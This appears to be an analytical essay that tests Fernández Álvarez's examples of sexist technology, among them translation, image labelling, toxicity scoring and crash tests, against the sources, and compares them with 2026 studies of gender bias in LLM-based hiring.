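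On 30 June the Advisory Committee reviewed the group's progress and its experts' proposals, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Laboratorio de Ideas de la AESIA abre nuevas líneas de trabajo* (2026). The ministry did not disclose the proposals. The lab had also met women's associations, secondary school pupils and older people to hear their concerns. When the University of Deusto announced Fernández's membership on 15 July, it did not report anything she had said in the group, and it said the findings would inform policy later.

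No report from the group has surfaced since, so its advice can't yet be compared with AESIA's decisions. AESIA's commitment to technical tests is the one to follow most closely, because the tests could check products on sale in Spain for bias, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with three classifiers. But AESIA made that commitment in March, and Fernández can claim some credit for it only if her group's recommendations shape what the agency tests or how it reports the results.

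## Her argument that technology can be sexist, and how its examples hold up

Fernández Álvarez opens her 2021 chapter with its conclusion, that technology can be sexist. She calls a technology sexist when it serves women worse because its makers treated men as the standard, even if they meant no harm. A reader who reserves the word for people with hostile attitudes could reject her conclusion and still accept every factual claim in the chapter. However, several of those claims need correcting.

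### From snow ploughs to software

Until 2011, the Swedish town of Karlskoga cleared snow from its main roads first and from pavements and cycle paths last. This suited people who drove straight to work better than those, mostly women, who walked or took the bus and stopped at a school or a shop on the way. The Spanish planner Inés Sánchez de Madariaga calls such trips the "mobility of care". After a gender audit, the town began clearing pavements, cycle lanes and the streets near schools first. Fernández thinks the original planners, probably men, planned for the journeys they knew and didn't think of women.

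The example, which she took from Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women*, shows well how people can build in a disadvantage without meaning to. The evidence for the benefits is weaker. Fernández says the new order saved money on health care, because Swedish hospitals had recorded three times as many snow and ice injuries among pedestrians as in car accidents. That is a reason to expect savings, but she doesn't say how many injuries there were before and after the change. She also implies that some figures on working parents' trips persuaded Karlskoga, but they come from an American conference paper.

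She finds the same male default in crash-test dummies and emojis. The most common dummy is 175 cm tall. According to a University of Virginia study she cites, women wearing seat belts are 73 per cent more likely than men to be seriously injured in a frontal crash. But the study compared injuries, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from the dummies. Fernández also says that phone makers drew a man for the code U+1F4BB, which she takes to mean a person at a laptop, but the code stands for the laptop alone. Her general point still holds, since companies did draw men for other emojis whose definitions left the sex open, such as the police officer.

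With machine learning, nobody even has to choose the standard, because the program learns it from the data and, Fernández argues, can strengthen it. Developers reuse the same data, so one skew can reach many systems whose makers never examined it. She borrows a comparison from John Herschel, who wrote in 1842 that an unnoticed error in a table of logarithms was like a sunken rock, because nobody could tell how many ships it had wrecked. In *When AI Met Gender*, Seo and Chung make a similar case about the labour market, describing a vicious circle in which biased AI deepens the inequality it learned from.

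### Turkish pronouns and men who cook

Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it", so a program translating into English has to choose one of the three. Fernández reports that Google Translate produced "she is a cook" and "he is an engineer", and even "she is lazy" and "he is hard-working". Marcelo Prates, Pedro Avelar and Luís Lamb tested the program more systematically, using a long list of occupations in a dozen languages without gendered pronouns, including Basque. It used "he" more often than men's share of those jobs in the United States would justify. The texts it learned from may already have contained too many men, so this result doesn't quite prove that the program exaggerated the imbalance in its data.

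The chapter was out of date on this point. Google began offering translations in both genders in December 2018, not in 2020 as Fernández says, and sentences from Turkish into English were among the first it covered. But its engineers later acknowledged that the first version had missed up to 40 per cent of eligible Turkish queries, so her complaint was still partly fair.

Fernández also tells how Schiebinger, who chaired the Commission's expert group, ran Spanish interviews with her through the program and found that it attributed everything she had said and researched to "he". Spanish often omits the subject of a sentence, and the program supplied "he" where the subject was missing, an error that doesn't require a stereotype about a particular job.

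The photographs of people cooking are the best evidence for her claim that a program can strengthen a bias. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied a program that labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Women made up 67 per cent of the cooks in the photographs used for training, but the program labelled 84 per cent of the cooks in new photographs as women. Fernández gives the training figure as 77 per cent rather than 67.

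This can happen when a program can make out the frying pan in a photograph but not the cook. If its only other information is that 67 cooks in 100 are women, it will be right most often by answering "woman" for every unclear photograph. If half the photographs are unclear and it labels the rest correctly, about 84 per cent of its answers overall will be "woman". The real program was more complicated, but it also relied on the link between activity and gender.

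In 100 new photographs with the same mix, 33 people would be men, but the program would label only 16 people as men. It would therefore mistake at least 17 men, about half, for women. Fernández is right that the program had trouble with men who cook, but wrong that it could not identify them. In the Colombian conversation that Fernández Álvarez and colleagues published, she goes further and says that such systems learned from photographs "exclusively" of women cooking, which contradicts the 77 per cent she had given a few minutes earlier.

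Cooking was also an extreme case. Most activities in the collection leaned towards men. Across 212 activities, the bias grew by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 17 for cooking, but it grew in fewer than half of the activities. Amplification does happen, but a developer can't assume that it will or know in advance how large it will be.

Zhao and colleagues cut the average amplification for activities by 40.5 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy, by adjusting the program's answers as a group so that the share of women for each activity stayed close to the share in the training photographs. For cooking, men's share rose only from 16 to 20 per cent, and even a perfect correction would only have restored the 67 to 33 split between women and men in the training photographs. The program was a research prototype, so there is no later product to compare. But in *Balanced Datasets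 Are Not Enough* (2019), several of the same researchers balanced the training photographs by gender and found that programs still amplified the link between gender and activity. A program can apparently pick up gender from other things in the picture that the balancing did not change.

### Names and toxic comments

CoNLL-2003 is a collection of news stories, with the names of people, places and organisations marked by hand, that developers use to train programs to find names in text. Fernández says it has five times as many men's names as women's and that programs trained on it are worse at recognising new women's names. She also says its compilers began gathering online news in 2003, but the English stories are Reuters reports from August and December 1996. The compilers released the collection for a competition held in 2003.

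Her bibliography lists no source for the fivefold figure, but there is good support for the effect. In *Man Is to Person as Woman Is to Location* (2019), Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues tested several name-finding programs on 139 years of American baby names and found that they missed more women's names than men's. A program might, for example, take Charlotte for the city. The people who marked the stories need not have done anything wrong, since Reuters may have written more about men.

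Researchers still use the collection, partly because changing it would make new results hard to compare with old ones. Newer programs usually learn from much more text first, so they should depend less on the collection's balance of names. Fernández is right that nobody knows how many older systems relied on it.

Her last AI example is about comments that websites filter as toxic. She attributes the scores, from 2017, to "Google's Sentiment Analyzer", but they came from Perspective, a tool by Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Fernández seems to have merged Perspective with Google's sentiment tool, a separate product that rated text from negative to positive and met similar criticism that year.

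Jessamyn West, an American librarian, typed 14 short sentences into Perspective and published the results. Fernández quotes four of the scores correctly: 20 per cent for "I am a man", 41 for "I am a woman", 85 for "I am a black woman" and 87 for "I am a gay black woman". The pattern looks different when West's other scores are included.

| Score for "I am a..." | No race mentioned | White | Black |
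|---|---|---|---|
| man | 20% | 66% | 80% |
| woman | 41% | 77% | 85% |

Adding the word "white" raised the score for a man from 20 to 66 per cent. Women scored 21 points higher than men when the sentence left out race, but only 5 points higher when it said "black". Fernández presents the scores as an example of multiplying oppressions, but they are a poor example. Perspective raised the score for almost any mention of race, including the race of the majority. The face classifiers in *Gender Shades* are a much better example of intersectionality.

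She is right about the cause, though. Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported in 2018 that words for certain identities appeared unusually often in the toxic comments the program had learned from. Their addition of harmless Wikipedia passages containing the same words reduced the unfair scores without making the program less accurate overall. Jigsaw has since said it will end the service after 2026.

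### The New York bridges

Fernández likes to ask her students whether a bridge is neutral. She then tells them that in the 1920s New York built bridges between Manhattan and Long Island with roofs too low for buses, so that only people with cars could reach the leisure areas.

The story is really about the low bridges that the planner Robert Moses built over the parkways on Long Island. Robert Caro told it in his 1974 biography of Moses, relying on one of Moses's aides, and Langdon Winner made it famous in a 1980 essay on the politics of technology. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges objected that the authorities already banned buses from the parkways, and that other roads led to the beaches. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper pointed to a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. In support of the story, Thomas Campanella measured the bridges in 2017 and found that those on Moses's Southern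 State Parkway were lower than those on comparable roads. Moses may well have wanted to keep buses out permanently, but because of the ban, the bridges probably kept out few additional buses.

The story also fits badly with the rest of her argument. Moses supposedly excluded people on purpose, while most of her cases are about designers who meant no harm, so Karlskoga would be a better example for her students.

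### Diverse teams and other remedies

Fernández recommends diversity in data, models, teams and companies, a gender perspective from the start of a project, and regulation. She told the Colombian audience that leaving ethics to the companies would be like giving a fox the keys to the henhouse. Google corrected both Translate and Perspective without a law forcing it to, but it did so after outsiders had embarrassed it, so the corrections are weak evidence for leaving companies alone.

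Fernández wants diverse teams because she thinks people overlook what they have never experienced. She cites the all-male team behind an early crash-test dummy, none of whom imagined a pregnant woman driving. Her explanation is plausible, but she offers no comparison with a mixed team.

*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), a field experiment by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, tests part of the claim. About 400 AI engineers each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores. The researchers randomly chose which engineers received better training data, a reminder about bias or technical advice, and compared the predictions with the actual scores of about 20,000 people. Biased data caused most of the bias. Programs by women and by engineers from minorities were no less biased than the others.

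That counts against the idea that a woman will write fairer code because she is a woman. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved them, which is some support for mixed teams. In real projects, a colleague's experience may matter most when the team decides what to build and whom to test it on. The experiment could not measure that, because the engineers worked alone on a task the researchers had set.

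### Language models in hiring

In February 2026, Fernández told the Basque Parliament that unmonitored AI ends up automating exclusion. By then, researchers were testing language models as recruiters, and their results differ from what her chapter would lead a reader to expect.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 13 models pairs of otherwise identical applications from men and women for real entry-level jobs in the United States. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, picked men for a first interview 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.8 points, and the other two showed no gap. Because the study included only one model from 2023, it can't establish that the whole earlier generation favoured men.

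In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs, and all of them chose the candidate with a woman's name more often. This preference almost disappeared when the models rated each CV separately, so the result depends a good deal on how the employer uses the model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting and also found that women scored higher, though for one model the gap could have been due to chance.

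In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found that finished models selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men across 177 occupations. To look for the cause, they compared ten models before and after alignment, the later stage of training in which developers adapt a model to human norms and preferences. The advantage for women was small before alignment and about five times as large afterwards.

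This is a problem for Fernández's account, in which bias comes from society through the data and works against women. In this study, most of the bias arose during alignment, when companies tried to make the models behave well. The study also found that belonging to two of the groups it examined, as Black women do, had no effect beyond the sum of the separate effects. Disabled candidates did worse than others, and alignment increased their disadvantage.

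Models may develop biases without biased data. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a game in which models assigned candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs. All the candidates were equally likely to succeed, but the models formed stereotypes from the feedback, and did so more readily than human players.

An audit in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026 comes closer to Fernández's view. The researchers had six AI models write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, then had models assess them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The average gap between women and men in these assessments was almost zero, but women fared worse than men in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. Even after the researchers removed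 direct references to gender, a classifier identified the intended gender from the wording 81 per cent of the time.

The gaps were small, about 2.7 per cent of the score in the most segregated occupations, as Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School explains in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). But where women held less than a tenth of the jobs, a female candidate's chance of passing the first selection was 4.8 percentage points lower. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern with Mexican CVs. Women applying as truck drivers scored higher when the researchers presented them as men, and men applying as nurses scored higher when presented as women.

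Carrasco Farré thinks these opposite effects explain why earlier studies disagreed. The effects can't explain all of the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues found an advantage for women on average, and a larger one in better-paid occupations. Differences in the models, jobs and prompts probably matter too. Being favoured in selection also doesn't guarantee women equal treatment later. A Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses found that the same candidate received different salary advice depending on gender, to women's disadvantage, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Interactive* (2026).

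### Correcting software and correcting people

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He had worked on a study of a health care algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used the cost of their care as a measure of need. After finding the fault, the researchers could work with the manufacturer to reduce it. An earlier experiment of his had shown that employers favoured applicants with white-sounding names, but there was no comparable way to correct the employers' bias.

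The hiring studies support him on finding bias. Gao and colleagues tested each model on 48,048 pairs of male and female applications, far more than a human recruiter would review. Fixing the bias is harder. In the PNAS audit, telling the models to be neutral made almost no difference, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent. Carrasco Farré therefore recommends auditing each occupation separately, since an average that looks fair can hide unfair treatment in most jobs.

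An auditor also needs access. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms in July 2026, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, with little or no explanation. Biased software can also affect more applicants than a prejudiced manager can. Wang and colleagues point out that a minority of employers account for most human discrimination in hiring, whereas similar language models could repeat one bias across the whole labour market. A good correction could spread just as widely.

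Fernández doubts that people will look hard enough. She warned the Colombian audience about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion because it seems objective, and her 2025 talk on the Eliza effect dealt with a related tendency among chatbot users. She also fears a society in which people attend to first-class citizens while algorithms deal with everyone else, and she has raised concerns about the environmental impact of running the machines.

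Her case for regulation is strongest in hiring. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers. A public agency with access to an employer's software can test it for bias by running thousands of paired applications through it, which a rejected applicant can't do.
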